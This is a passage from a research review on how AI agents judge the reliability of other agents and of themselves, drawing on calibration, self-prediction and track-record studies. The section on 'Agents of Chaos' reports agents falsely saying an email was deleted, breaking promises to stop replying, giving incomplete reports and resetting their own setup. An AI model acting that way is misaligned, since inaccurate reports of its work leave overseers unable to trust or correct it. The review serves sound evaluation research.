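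The pattern is clearer in Google's Gemma 3 models, which come in several sizes. The 27-billion-parameter model judged the 4-billion-parameter model's answers with 83.1% accuracy, while the smaller model judged its own answers with 68.7% accuracy. The smaller model judged the larger one's answers with 79.4% accuracy. The larger model gets 78.8% of the exam right, so even after training, the smaller model was barely more accurate than an observer that accepted every answer.

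All these observers had learned from marked answers by the partner they were judging, so they had a kind of track record to draw on. Xiao and colleagues also tested five smaller models without any such training, which is closer to a first meeting. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of every model's answers, including its own, with AUROC values from 0.79 to 0.84 (0.5 is chance). Mistral 7B's values ranged from 0.51 to 0.63. Qwen3-8B judged Gemma 3 4B's answers better than Gemma did, scoring 0.82 to Gemma's 0.59.

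### How much depends on the partner

If judging answers depends mostly on knowledge, an observer should not need to know much about the particular partner. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training one copy of Qwen3-8B on answers from eight models together. On the same exam, it judged each of the eight more accurately than an observer trained on that partner alone. It also worked on two models it had not been trained on. For Phi-3-mini it reached 80.0%, against 78.7% for an observer trained on Phi-3-mini's own answers. For Qwen3-32B, the shared observer and the one trained on that model were nearly equal.

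The researchers then withheld information from this observer to find out what it relied on. Showing it the partner's chosen option as well as the question raised accuracy by seven points. Showing it the full wording of the answer raised accuracy further, so phrasing carries some information about whether an answer is right. Removing the partner's name had a smaller effect, lowering accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3% in the version that showed only the chosen option. The name was useful because the observer had trained on that partner's results, so a stranger's name would not have helped as much.

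A change of subject matter hurt the observer's estimates more than a change of partner did. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the observer trained on the exam still ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.896. But its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for an observer trained on TriviaQA. Adjusting its probabilities with a twentieth of the new data reduced the error to 0.031. When an agent moves to a new kind of work, its ranking of answers by reliability may therefore hold up better than its estimates of how likely each answer is to be correct.

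### Why confident wrong answers are so damaging

An observer that cannot check an answer has to go by how it looks. Suppose that every right answer looks right, and that a fraction f of wrong answers look right too. A partner with true accuracy a will then appear to be right at the rate

a + (1 − a) × f

If the observer catches every mistake, f is 0 and the apparent rate equals the true rate. If it catches none, f is 1 and every partner appears to be right all the time. When f is 0.8, meaning the observer misses four wrong answers in five, a partner that is right 70% of the time appears to be right 94% of the time, and one that is right 40% of the time appears to be right 88% of the time. The 30-point difference between them shrinks to six points because it is multiplied by 1 − f. Reading more answers does not correct this, since it only makes the observer's estimate of the apparent rate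 more precise.

For language models, f tends to be high because their wrong answers are as fluent as their right ones. An observer can guard against this by working out the answer independently and comparing the two, but if it makes the same mistake, the agreement looks like confirmation. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites Chalamalasetti and Vajjala's finding that language-model judges tend to give wrong answers too much credit when they have no reference answer.

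The formula leaves out correct answers that look wrong, which would lower the apparent rate if they were included. An observer that knows less than its partner may well reject a correct answer because it is unfamiliar. But when plausible mistakes are the main problem, such an observer will usually overestimate its partner.

### Predicting what a learner will do next

Sometimes the observer has to predict a partner's next step from unfinished work. The study of GPT-4.1's estimates of learners' success, mentioned earlier, tests this using ten university students who thought aloud while solving chemistry problems with tutoring software. The data cover 630 graded steps.

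In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, GPT-4.1 was first given only a student's latest remark. Its estimates of the student's chance of success averaged 0.688, which was 0.325 too high. When it was also given the problem, the student's earlier entries and the tutor's feedback, the average rose to 0.832, which was 0.468 too high. The AUROC rose only from 0.528 to 0.572.

Asking for a plain yes or no reduced the overestimate to 0.057 with the short context and 0.198 with the long one, but accuracy was still only 54.0% and 52.5%. The students got about 36% of the steps right, so an observer that always predicted failure would have been right about 64% of the time. WizardLM-2, a small open model, overestimated the students even more than GPT-4.1 did.

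The researchers suspect that the models were trained on too many polished solutions. When they asked GPT-4.1 to continue a student's thoughts, it turned the remark "Two atoms" into a complete multi-step calculation. Its continuations followed the preceding text far more smoothly than the students' own words did, and the gap widened with the longer context. An observer that fills in a student's reasoning so readily may be predicting how the problem should be solved rather than how this student will handle it.

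These figures come from human beginners and very simple prompts, so the error may not be the same size when agents judge one another. The students' hesitant remarks at least contained signs of difficulty, whereas a struggling language model may write as smoothly as a competent one.

### Teaching a weaker model

An earlier experiment had more success, with more evidence for the observer to use. In Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, a teacher model could explain only some of the questions to a student model and had to choose which. The teacher saw a few of the student's previous predictions, both with and without help. For each new question it then imitated the student in order to estimate

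benefit = student's confidence in the right answer with help − the same confidence without help

The teacher model explained the questions where this estimate was highest. The main tests used Flan-T5-XL as the teacher and the smaller Flan-T5-Large as the student, on yes/no questions that require background knowledge and some reasoning. Explaining a fifth of the questions raised the student's accuracy by up to seven points. Choosing questions by the teacher's own confidence did not work, because what the teacher finds easy is a poor guide to where the student needs help.

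The student reached 71% when the teacher explained 40% of the questions, but only 63% when it explained all of them, because some of the explanations were wrong. When the teacher could use the student's actual confidence instead of an estimate, the student reached 76% with explanations for only 20% of the questions. The teacher's estimates were useful, but they missed a lot about the student.

In these tests the teacher also had the right answers. When it had to treat its own answers as correct, the gain from explaining a fifth of the questions fell to about two points. The gain was as high as five points when LLaMA-65B taught LLaMA-7B, since the teacher was much stronger and more often right. Working out what kind of help the student needed was harder than deciding when it needed help. Saha and colleagues tried to tailor the teacher's explanations to the particular student, which added about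 two points, but the effect was not statistically significant in a repeat with the larger LLaMA teacher.

### Asking about reasoning

More recent work tries to estimate people's expertise from conversation, but some of these studies have no way to measure how accurate the estimates are. In *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?*, for example, Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o assess a student's competence from scripted conversations with a professor. Because the student was fictional, there was no real ability to compare with the assessment.

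*RecQuest* (2025) has language models rate users' knowledge of a subject on a three-level scale. One version updates its estimate after each message but can never lower it. The designers wanted stable estimates, but under this rule one impressive remark early on can leave the estimate too high for the rest of the conversation.

*Clarify User Expertise* (2026) describes how such overestimates arise. A system that judged people by their past questions rated one chemistry user as "proficient" instead of "competent", the correct level, because of the user's advanced vocabulary. The researchers' own system, PASSING, asked follow-up questions about the user's reasoning and rated the user correctly. One of its techniques is to describe a short, concrete situation and ask what the person would do first.

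The example concerns a single user, so it illustrates the method but doesn't show how often it works. But the reasoning behind it applies more strongly to language-model partners, because almost any of them can produce expert vocabulary. An observer would learn more by setting a small problem that it can solve itself and checking the partner's first step.

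## What agents say about their own abilities

An observer that has no suitable problem to test its partner with can ask the partner how likely it is to succeed. The answer is useful if it is close to the partner's actual success rate or differs from it in a predictable way. For example, an observer that knows its partner always claims 30 points more than it achieves can subtract 30, but no single correction works if the gap changes from task to task.

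### Predicting success on short tasks

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) compared how well Llama, GPT and Claude models expected to do on tasks with how well they did. The newest models were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first of three experiments, each model read 1,140 short Python tasks and estimated its chance of solving each one in a single attempt, then separately tried to solve them. The instructions warned that failing a task the model had expected to solve would be "a very costly mistake", but every model expected to solve more tasks than it did.

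More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. Most models tended to give higher chances of success to the tasks they could solve, so their estimates ranked tasks better than guessing would. The Claude models' rankings also seemed to improve with capability, but most were worse than those of several Llama and GPT models.

Barkan and colleagues switched off hidden reasoning in the models that have it, so that a model couldn't solve a task before estimating its chance of success. Agents in normal use don't have this restriction, so they may give better estimates on short tasks by trying them first.

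### Learning from failure

In the second experiment, the models acted as contractors. Each contract paid $1 for a correct Python program and cost $1 for a wrong one, and a model could decline any contract. It saw nine contracts in a row, along with its earlier decisions and results. It could solve half of them on average, so accepting every contract would earn an average of zero, while judging its own ability perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per contract. The researchers ran 512 such sequences.

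GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or choices, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut its acceptance rate to about half, and its profit rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more on the ninth contract than on the first, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. No model lowered its average estimate to the true 50%, despite instructions to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

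Sonnet 3.5 became more cautious about all contracts but did not get better at telling which ones it could complete. Its acceptance rate fell much more than its stated chances of success did, so an observer would have learned more about its new caution from the contracts it declined than from the chances it stated.

However, the models did use their stated chances of success when choosing contracts. For a given amount of money won or lost so far, each model mostly accepted contracts when its stated chance was above a certain cutoff and declined them when it was below. An observer that had learned a partner's cutoff could treat a stated chance near it as a sign of doubt, even if the number looked high.

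### Losing track on long tasks

Barkan and colleagues tested whether agents estimate their own chance of success better once they have started work. They used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes a reported problem in an existing software project. Five OpenAI models and five Claude models could each make up to 70 tool calls (running a command, for example) per task. Each model estimated its chance of success after every call and again after submitting its work.

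All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in this experiment, became substantially less overconfident. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off ranked their tasks significantly better after submitting than after the first call, but the other six models did not. Models with reasoning switched on did no better than the rest, and some did worse.

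The Sonnet models' rankings improved early in a task and then fell below where they had started. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they would fail, until confidence levels in the two groups were more similar. A progress report from one of these models was therefore a worse guide to its eventual success late in a task than early on. Several of the models' rankings recovered when they were asked to reflect on the work they had submitted.

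### Knowing the question or knowing oneself

A partner can predict its own successes better than chance by recognising tasks that are hard for almost every model, without knowing anything about itself in particular. Barkan and colleagues drew their contracts from 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed, with small adjustments for two models released later. A model could have ranked these contracts perfectly using only knowledge of what language models in general can do.

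*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) tested 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for individuated metacognition. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, and the paper calls it individuated if a model can assess its own ability on a question, beyond what holds for models generally, without trying to answer. The study used six sets of questions and asked each model to predict, yes or no, whether it could answer each question correctly.

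The researchers then compared the models in pairs. If models judge their own abilities accurately, one that says it can answer a question should do better than one that says it can't. The researchers used Kendall's tau, a correlation where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match, to measure how well these claims matched performance. The average was 0.037 for general-knowledge questions and 0.025 for olympiad mathematics.

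Even these small figures are too high as measures of the models' self-knowledge. A model that refused every question and always said it could not answer would seem very self-aware compared with a stronger, more confident model, without having judged any question individually. When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar overall accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every set but one.

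The exception was a set of school competition mathematics problems, with an average of 0.072. Models with reasoning training often worked out the answers to these problems before saying whether they could. The effect came from pairs in which only one model had such training, and it was not significant in the other pairs. Moran and Whiting do not count such statements as self-knowledge, since the model is reporting the result of an attempt. The report is still useful to an observer, though getting it may take as much work as having the partner do the task.

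The researchers also compared a model's own report with the consensus, the average of all the models' yes/no judgements. To get the model's own report, they asked it the same question 20 times and took the share of yes answers. The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether the model would answer correctly, where 0.5 is guessing. The last column gives the result for a simple classifier they trained on features of the question and of the model's reasoning about its chances, including how often it used words such as "maybe" and "wait".

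| Questions | Partner | Own report | Consensus | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.683 |
| General knowledge | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.657 |
| Academic subjects | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.706 |
| Law | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.788 |
| School competition mathematics | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.703 |
| Olympiad mathematics | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.619 |
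| Scientific code | Llama 3.1-70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.539 |

The consensus predicted better in six of the seven rows, and the remaining row was almost a tie. This result alone does not prove that the models lack private knowledge of themselves, because averaging many models cancels out errors peculiar to each and could let the consensus beat a model that had such knowledge. The pairwise comparison is stronger evidence, although yes-or-no answers leave out any finer differences in confidence.

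The classifier beat the model's own report in four rows, so the reasoning sometimes contained signs of trouble that were missing from the final answer. An observer could use these signs if it saw the reasoning and had labeled examples to learn from.

These results suggest that self-reports track the question's difficulty more than the model's own ability. If one partner accepts a question and another declines it, the difference mostly reflects how readily each accepts questions. That readiness is partly a stable trait, since models that were more confident than others on one set of questions tended to be more confident on the rest. Gemini models were consistently the most overconfident.

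If several partners all decline a question, it is probably hard, but their shared sense of difficulty also has limited accuracy. On general-knowledge questions, it correlated at 0.59 with the models' actual difficulty in answering. The correlation fell to 0.23 without the questions on which nearly all the models agreed.

This finding agrees with Xiao and colleagues' earlier result that Llama had no advantage over Qwen in judging Llama's answers. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim research report, however, describes recent frontier models that can assess their confidence in their own knowledge and make decisions based on it. The results differ between factual and reasoning questions, and between multiple-choice and short-answer questions. Moran and Whiting's negative result may therefore depend partly on how they asked their questions.

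### Training a model to predict itself

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) found evidence of a different kind of private self-knowledge. They asked models to predict features of their own answers, such as whether a number they gave would be even or which letter would come second. Without training, the models did about as well as if they had always given the most common answer. Training GPT-4o on examples of its own behaviour raised its accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4% on new sets of questions.

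The researchers then trained GPT-4o on the same examples of Llama 3.1 70B's behaviour. Llama predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, even though GPT-4o was more capable. That suggests Llama was using information about itself that an outsider could not get from the examples. The method failed on harder tasks, such as predicting features of a story the model would write.

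This does not contradict Moran and Whiting's result, because a model can predict that it will choose option B without being able to tell whether B is right. An observer assessing competence needs to know whether B is right.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, trained ten small open models to estimate their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic before answering them. Before training, the models' stated estimates had an average correlation of 0.04 with their true accuracy. After training, the average correlation was 0.73 on held-out topics from the same datasets.

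The first figure comes from a number the model wrote, and the second from a probe, a small added component that reads the network's internal activity. The adjusted network can no longer answer questions, so an agent using this method would have to run it alongside the ordinary one and pass its estimate on to the observer.

Yax and colleagues found that the trained estimates often followed the model's consistency instead of its accuracy. Accuracy here is the probability the model gives to the correct option. Consistency measures how far the model concentrates its probability on any one option:

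consistency = 1 − H / log M

H is the entropy of the model's answer probabilities, which measures how spread out they are, and M is the number of options. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. Its consistency is about 0.88 whichever option is correct, but its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

After training, one model, Qwen3.5-9B, gave estimates of its own ability on medical questions that correlated more with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). It greatly overestimated itself on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, its estimates correlated more with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, while the medical test covered new specialities. Across all ten models, estimates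 followed accuracy more closely when the test questions were similar to the training material, and consistency more closely when they were less similar.

An observer could in principle get much of this information without the partner's help. It can check consistency by asking the same question in several separate conversations. Yax and colleagues also compare the accuracy signal with what an outsider could learn by watching the model answer similar questions. Neither method would expose a confident error on an unfamiliar subject, where the observer most needs a warning.

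### Inferring confidence from requests for help

An agent's choice between acting alone and asking for help also suggests how confident it is. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) used such choices to estimate the accuracy that eight models implicitly assign to their own predictions. Each model used real records to predict outcomes, such as whether a lender had approved a loan or whether readers had labelled a comment toxic. It then either acted on the prediction or passed the decision to a human.

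In one version, the researchers also showed the model how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases. They varied that accuracy and measured how often each model asked for help at each level. They then removed the accuracy figure and measured the rate again. If a model now asked for help as often as it had when shown a figure of 90%, they took its self-estimate to be 90%.

By this measure, the models' average self-estimates ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B, while their actual average accuracy was between 75% and 80%. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. These self-estimates are rough because some models' requests for help did not fall steadily as the indicated accuracy rose.

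GPT-5-mini's self-estimates averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but in individual conditions they ranged from 38 points too low on loans to 27 points too high on toxic comments. Subtracting the average error of two points would correct neither error. Qwen3.5-9B's errors were more consistent in direction, ranging from 2 points too low to 41 points too high, but they still varied too much for a single correction to work.

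A request for help is also an ambiguous sign of how sure an agent is. GPT-5-nano asked for help with half its decisions when the indicated accuracy was about 91%, while GPT-5-mini reached that rate only when the indicated accuracy was about 53%. An observer would see far more requests from GPT-5-nano and might conclude that it was less sure of its answers, when it may only have a stricter standard for deciding without help. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate and still asked for help often.

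DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also trained Qwen3.5-9B to state its accuracy and work out the expected cost before deciding. With the hint, its decisions were almost perfect. Without the hint, it made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. These figures tended to be too high. An observer reading that reasoning would see a precise estimate and a valid calculation, but no sign that the estimate was made up.

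### Reports of finished work

Agents also misreport work they have already done. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes agents that ran on Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and had their own email accounts, file storage and chat channels. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. The resulting cases show that certain errors happen, but not how often.

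In one case, a researcher asked an agent named Ash to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so with the researcher's approval it reset its own email setup. It reported that the secret was gone, but Ash's owner then found the message still in the mailbox on the email provider's website. Ash may have been wrong because it had lost its own access to the account, which it did not mention in its report.

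Other reports were misleading because they used words loosely. Ash told a researcher that it had deleted the researcher's name from its memory. It had removed the name from its files, but the name was still in the current conversation, which the model could read. Ash also announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then replied whenever someone new addressed it. It could not have kept that promise because it had no way to block incoming messages.

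The researcher asked another agent, Jarvis, to list every email from a 12-hour period, and it returned six. When asked to check again, it returned 18. Asking again worked here, but Ash's owner needed evidence from outside the conversation. An observer that can inspect the mailbox, open the file or run the program does not have to decide whether the agent's report is honest, mistaken or badly worded.

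Shapira and colleagues attribute such failures partly to the lack of a self-model, meaning that the agents do not reliably recognise when a task is beyond them. The agents could install software and change their own instructions, but did not reliably hand control back to a person when they should have.

### Capability descriptions

When agents from different organisations meet, an observer may see a partner's description of itself before they exchange any messages. Communication protocols, which set the format and order of messages, can provide this description. In Google's Agent2Agent protocol, for example, an agent publishes a file called an agent card, which lists its skills and how to reach it. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) compares nine open-source protocols and treats how agents discover one another as one of five main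 differences between the protocols. Decentralised discovery, which does not depend on a central directory, is still rare.

Such a description helps an observer rule out partners that don't offer the right service, but it is much weaker evidence of competence. Sander and colleagues note that developers create an agent's role and skills mainly through prompts and their choice of model. A developer can write "expert in tax law" in a prompt and in a public description without making the agent any better at tax law. The hand-picked references in FIRE have a similar problem, although they at least come from past clients.

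How far an observer should discount a claim depends on how many incompetent partners make it too. Suppose half of the available agents are competent at a task, and 95% of those say so. If 80% of the incompetent ones make the same claim, the chance that an agent making it is competent is

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%

That is barely better than the 50% the observer started with. If only 10% of the incompetent agents made the claim, the chance would be about 90%. Overconfidence raises the share of incompetent agents that make the claim, because an agent that overestimates itself will sincerely claim skills it lacks. Agents may also deliberately understate their abilities, so a modest description can be inaccurate too.

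A researcher could test whether observers discount an agent's claims about its own abilities by showing them the same answers with different self-descriptions and measuring how much their reliance changes. The observers would also need some information about how often such claims are true, because otherwise there would be no correct amount to discount.

An incident involving Ash suggests that an agent may accept another's account too easily. After the email reset, Ash wrote a long post about it on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The post included the phrase "Nuclear options work". Another agent then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for accessing and deleting confidential information. The second agent apparently believed that the deletion had succeeded, although the email was still in the mailbox.

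## Estimating reliability from a partner's past answers

An observer that can see which of a partner's earlier answers were right does not have to rely on the partner's account of itself. But a short record leaves a lot of uncertainty. An observer that knows nothing else about a partner can start from a uniform prior, which treats every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After s right answers and f wrong ones, Bayes' rule gives a Beta distribution:

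P(accuracy = a | record) ∝ a^s × (1 − a)^f

With a uniform prior over a partner's accuracy, the posterior mean after s right answers and f wrong ones is (s + 1) / (s + f + 2), the same formula that TRAVOS uses for its trust score. After four right answers out of five, the mean is 5/7, or about 0.71. The true accuracy could still be very different, with about an 11% chance that it is above 0.9 and about the same chance that it is below 0.5.

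Five rounds are more useful for choosing between two partners, provided the partners differ a lot. Suppose one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, and the rounds are independent. After five rounds, the better partner has the better record 78.6% of the time, ties 15.8% of the time, and has the worse record 5.6% of the time. After twenty rounds, it has the worse record only 0.6% of the time. If the partners are right 90% and 80% of the time, the better one is ahead after five rounds only 48.7% of the time and behind 16.9% of the time.

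These figures assume that someone has marked the answers for the observer. An observer that marks them itself and misses four out of five wrong answers will, on average, score the 90% partner at 98% and the 60% partner at 92%. Over five rounds, the two will appear to tie 62% of the time, and the better one will appear ahead only 31% of the time.

### Reading the record before the question

*Epistemic Context Learning*, from January 2026, is a method for making a language model use its partners' records. The researchers had found that small models mostly judged the new answers when they saw the record, a new question and their partners' new answers all at once. Their method separates the steps:

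1. The observer reads only the history, which consists of past questions and each partner's answers. It cannot yet see the new question, so it cannot be swayed by whichever new answer sounds best.
2. It writes a profile of its partners. In one version this is a free summary, which might say that Tom got five out of five and John none. In the other, the observer names the most trustworthy partner.
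3. It receives this profile in place of the history, together with the new question and the partners' answers to it, and then gives its own answer.

The researchers trained two small models, Qwen 3-4B and Qwen 3-8B, to do this. Larger models followed the same steps without extra training. The table shows how often each observer named the most reliable of four partners. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU exam, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

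| Observer | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 96.7–98.9% | 50–52.5% |
| Qwen 3-8B | 82.2–86.7% | 40–42% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93.3% | 85–90% |
| GPT-5-mini | 98.9% | 90–92.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.8–100% | 92.5% |

The ranges come from two versions of the experiment, which differed in whether partners explained their answers to the new question. The observer named a partner before seeing those answers, so for the three untrained models the ranges show only how much results vary between runs. The test sets were also small, with 90 questions from MMLU-Pro and 40 from GPQA. GPT-5-mini's 90% on GPQA is compatible with a true rate from about 77% to 96%.

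### One partner that is always right

The reliable partner in these tests was always right, and the other three were always wrong. The researchers had Qwen3-30B write all four partners' answers, telling it to defend the correct answer for the reliable partner and wrong answers for the rest. An observer that knows the answer to one past question can therefore identify the reliable partner. If it knows the answers to 60% of such questions, it has a 99% chance of knowing at least one answer in five rounds. This may be why a longer history helped so little. GPT-5-mini's final accuracy was 84–87% with two past rounds and 87% with eight.

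The observer did have to know some answers, though, because the history did not show which of the partner's answers were correct. The recognition rates therefore partly measure the observer's own knowledge of the subject, which helps explain why the small models did worse on GPQA.

Qwen 3-8B's limited ability to answer the questions itself may not fully explain why it often failed to find the reliable partner. An observer that can answer half of the past questions could choose the partner it agrees with most often. If its mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong options and the four partners always picked four different options, it would find the reliable partner 67% of the time. Qwen 3-8B could answer about half of the GPQA questions on its own, but it found the reliable partner only 40–42% of the time.

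The researchers also tested a more natural group, in which Gemini 3 Flash was the strong partner and three much smaller models were the weak ones. The record made little difference to final answers in this group. When partners gave only their answers, it raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 82.2% to about 85% and lowered Gemini 3 Pro's from 87.8% to 85.6%. Each change amounts to two or three questions.

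### Whether the record affects the answer

An observer may name the reliable partner and then ignore that partner's answer. The reversal test described earlier, in which the partner with the good record gives a wrong answer, can detect this. The table shows final accuracy when the partners explained their new answers. The observers that read the history first wrote free summaries.

| Observer and questions | How it read the record | Normal | Reversed |
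|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B, mathematics | all at once | 86.5% | 81.1% |
| Qwen 2.5-3B, programming | all at once | 86.5% | 89.2% |
| Qwen 3-4B, MMLU-Pro | history first | 90.0% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, MMLU-Pro | history first | 93.3% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5-mini, MMLU-Pro | history first | 85.6% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, MMLU-Pro | history first | 98.9% | 52.2% |

Qwen 2.5-3B, which the researchers had trained to process all the input at once, made little use of its partners' past record and mostly followed their current answers. When both partners answered incorrectly, its accuracy fell to 48.7% in mathematics and 32.4% in programming.

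Most observers that first read the history followed the record. GPT-5-mini was the exception, although it almost always identified the reliable partner. The researchers suggest that it checked the trusted partner's answer against its own knowledge.

The table does not show how much of the difference is due to the method, because the models that read everything at once were also older and smaller, and had two partners instead of four. The paper reports no test in which a larger model read everything at once, so larger models may not need the separate steps.

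Trusting a partner with a good record can also make an observer abandon a correct answer. Gemini 3 Flash answered 90% of the GPQA questions correctly on its own. Its accuracy fell to 72.5% when it saw wrong answers from all four partners and had no record of their past answers. When it first used such a record to name its most trustworthy partner, its accuracy fell to 35%. Giving it its own independent reasoning alongside the partners' answers raised its accuracy to 55%.

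### Uneven skills

A single record of a partner's answers can be misleading if the partner is better at some tasks than at others. Suppose a partner is right 95% of the time in mathematics and 55% of the time when looking up facts. A record with equal numbers of answers from the two tasks suggests an accuracy of 75%, which is too low for mathematics and too high for looking up facts. The observer could keep a separate record for each kind of task, but then each record would be shorter, and somebody would have to decide how to group the tasks.

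Feng, Yang and Poria (2026), in *Σ-Mem*, avoid fixed subjects by giving more weight to past questions that resemble the new one. A language model turns each question into a list of numbers, so that similar questions get similar lists. Apart from a constant, a partner's score for a new question is

score = Σ result × similarity² × γ^age

The result is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Similarity is 1 when two questions have the same list and 0 when the lists are unrelated. Age is the number of questions since that result, and γ is a number below 1 that gives older results less weight. If γ is 0.9, a right answer to a mathematics question ten questions ago adds 0.35 to the partner's score for a very similar question and nothing to its score for an unrelated one.

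Like the trust scores in Sarker and colleagues' negotiations, this score ranks partners but does not give a probability of success. If older results kept their full weight, a partner with six right and four wrong answers to similar questions would score the same as one with two right and none wrong. This does little harm in Feng and colleagues' experiments, because every partner's answer to every question is checked against an outside answer key, but it would matter to an observer that had seen much more of one partner than of another.

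The experiments used three small models as partners: Gemma-3-4B for mathematics, Phi-4-mini for answering questions from retrieved documents, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B for programming. The researchers then tested the system on six sets of questions from other areas, such as science and everyday physical reasoning. The table compares ways of choosing an answer.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random partner | 54.9% |
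| Best single partner throughout | 57.5% |
| Majority vote | 59.1% |
| Partner with the highest score | 60.7% |
| Best partner for each part of the tests, known in advance | 60.8% |

Using the scores worked almost as well as knowing in advance which partner was best for each part of the tests. But even knowing this beat a majority vote by less than two points, so there was little to gain. The method also needs somebody to mark answers, and accuracy rose as the share of marked questions increased from 5% to 100%.

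Feng and colleagues also combined the memory with language models that read the partners' answers, which the observer never does when it uses only the scores. Qwen3.5-9B chose the right answer 60.0% of the time without the memory and 61.3% with it, slightly better than the scores alone. Smaller and older Qwen models did no better than the scores alone.

### When a partner changes

An estimate based on a plain count of successes falls slowly when a partner becomes less accurate. Suppose a partner gets 45 of its first 50 answers right, and then an update reduces its accuracy to 50%. After ten more answers, five of them right, the formula at the start of this section gives 51/62, or 0.82. Counting only the last ten answers gives 0.5, but an estimate from ten answers is much less precise.

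The fading in Feng and colleagues' score involves the same trade-off. If γ is 0.9, a result loses half its weight after about seven questions, and if γ is 0.99, after about 69. For a partner whose ability stays the same, the researchers show that the signal is stronger relative to the noise by a factor proportional to

√((1 + γ) / (1 − γ))

This is about 4.4 when γ is 0.9 and 14.1 when γ is 0.99. The higher γ therefore makes the estimate about three times as steady, but outdated results take about ten times as long to fade.

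Feng and colleagues tested the memory on streams of questions in which the evidence favoured a new partner to different degrees. In the stream with the strongest shift, Qwen3-0.6B without the memory still chose the Gemma partner about two-thirds of the time and was right on 46.2% of questions. With the memory, it was right on 71.1%. But when half the evidence favoured the old partner and half the new one, the memory lowered the accuracy of four of the five models. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, fell from 68.9% to 66.0%.

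The four models chose better from the current answers alone than with the memory. The researchers say that the memory accurately reflected an ambiguous stream. That may be true, but an observer with a contradictory record should rely more on the current answers.

A partner can also become less useful without becoming less competent. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain*, Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026) gave six agents, all copies of the same model, one passage of text each. Only two of the passages contained evidence for the answer. Three times per question, each agent could read another agent's answer and revise its own. A statistical rule selected whose answer the agent would read, and was updated based on how good the revised answer was.

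After 40 questions, the rule either kept what it had learned or started from scratch for another 40. When the same two agents continued to receive the evidence, this memory made Qwen3-32B agents consult another agent that had evidence 4.9 percentage points more often, and Gemma-4-31B agents 4.1 points more often. The quality of the final answers, measured by word overlap with the correct answer, changed by −1.3 points for Qwen and +0.2 points for Gemma, both within the margin of error.

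In a test with Qwen3.5-9B, the researchers then moved the evidence to two different agents, so that the memory favoured the wrong ones. The memory's effect on the final answers was 1.4 points worse than when the evidence stayed in place. The 95% interval ran from 3.5 points worse to 0.7 points better, so the experiment was too small to show whether an outdated record does harm.

In an earlier part of the study, Chu and colleagues let the language model choose whom to consult, after showing it how often it had consulted each agent and the average result. The statistical rule selected the agents with the best average results more often than the language model did, but this advantage in choosing partners did not reliably produce better answers. This is one of the few direct comparisons between a language model and a formula using the same record.

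A partner's abilities can be uneven across tasks and also change over time. In one of Chu and Huang's scenarios, an agent schedules three jobs, the first and third of one kind and the second of another. After the first job, a software change affects only that kind of work. The partner's result on the second job doesn't help predict how it will do on the third, and its result on the first helps only if its performance on that kind of work is likely to have stayed the same after the change. An observer that simply counted both results would include an irrelevant one and give too much weight to one that may be out of date.

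### Partners that make the same mistakes

Separate records do not show whether partners tend to fail together. Suppose two partners each answer 70% of yes/no questions correctly. If their errors are independent and they agree on an answer, the probability that it is right is

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.84

If the partners are copies that always make the same mistakes, their agreement adds no evidence, and the probability that their shared answer is correct is still 0.7. Each partner's individual record is the same whether they are copies or independent, so the observer also has to track how often they are right or wrong together.

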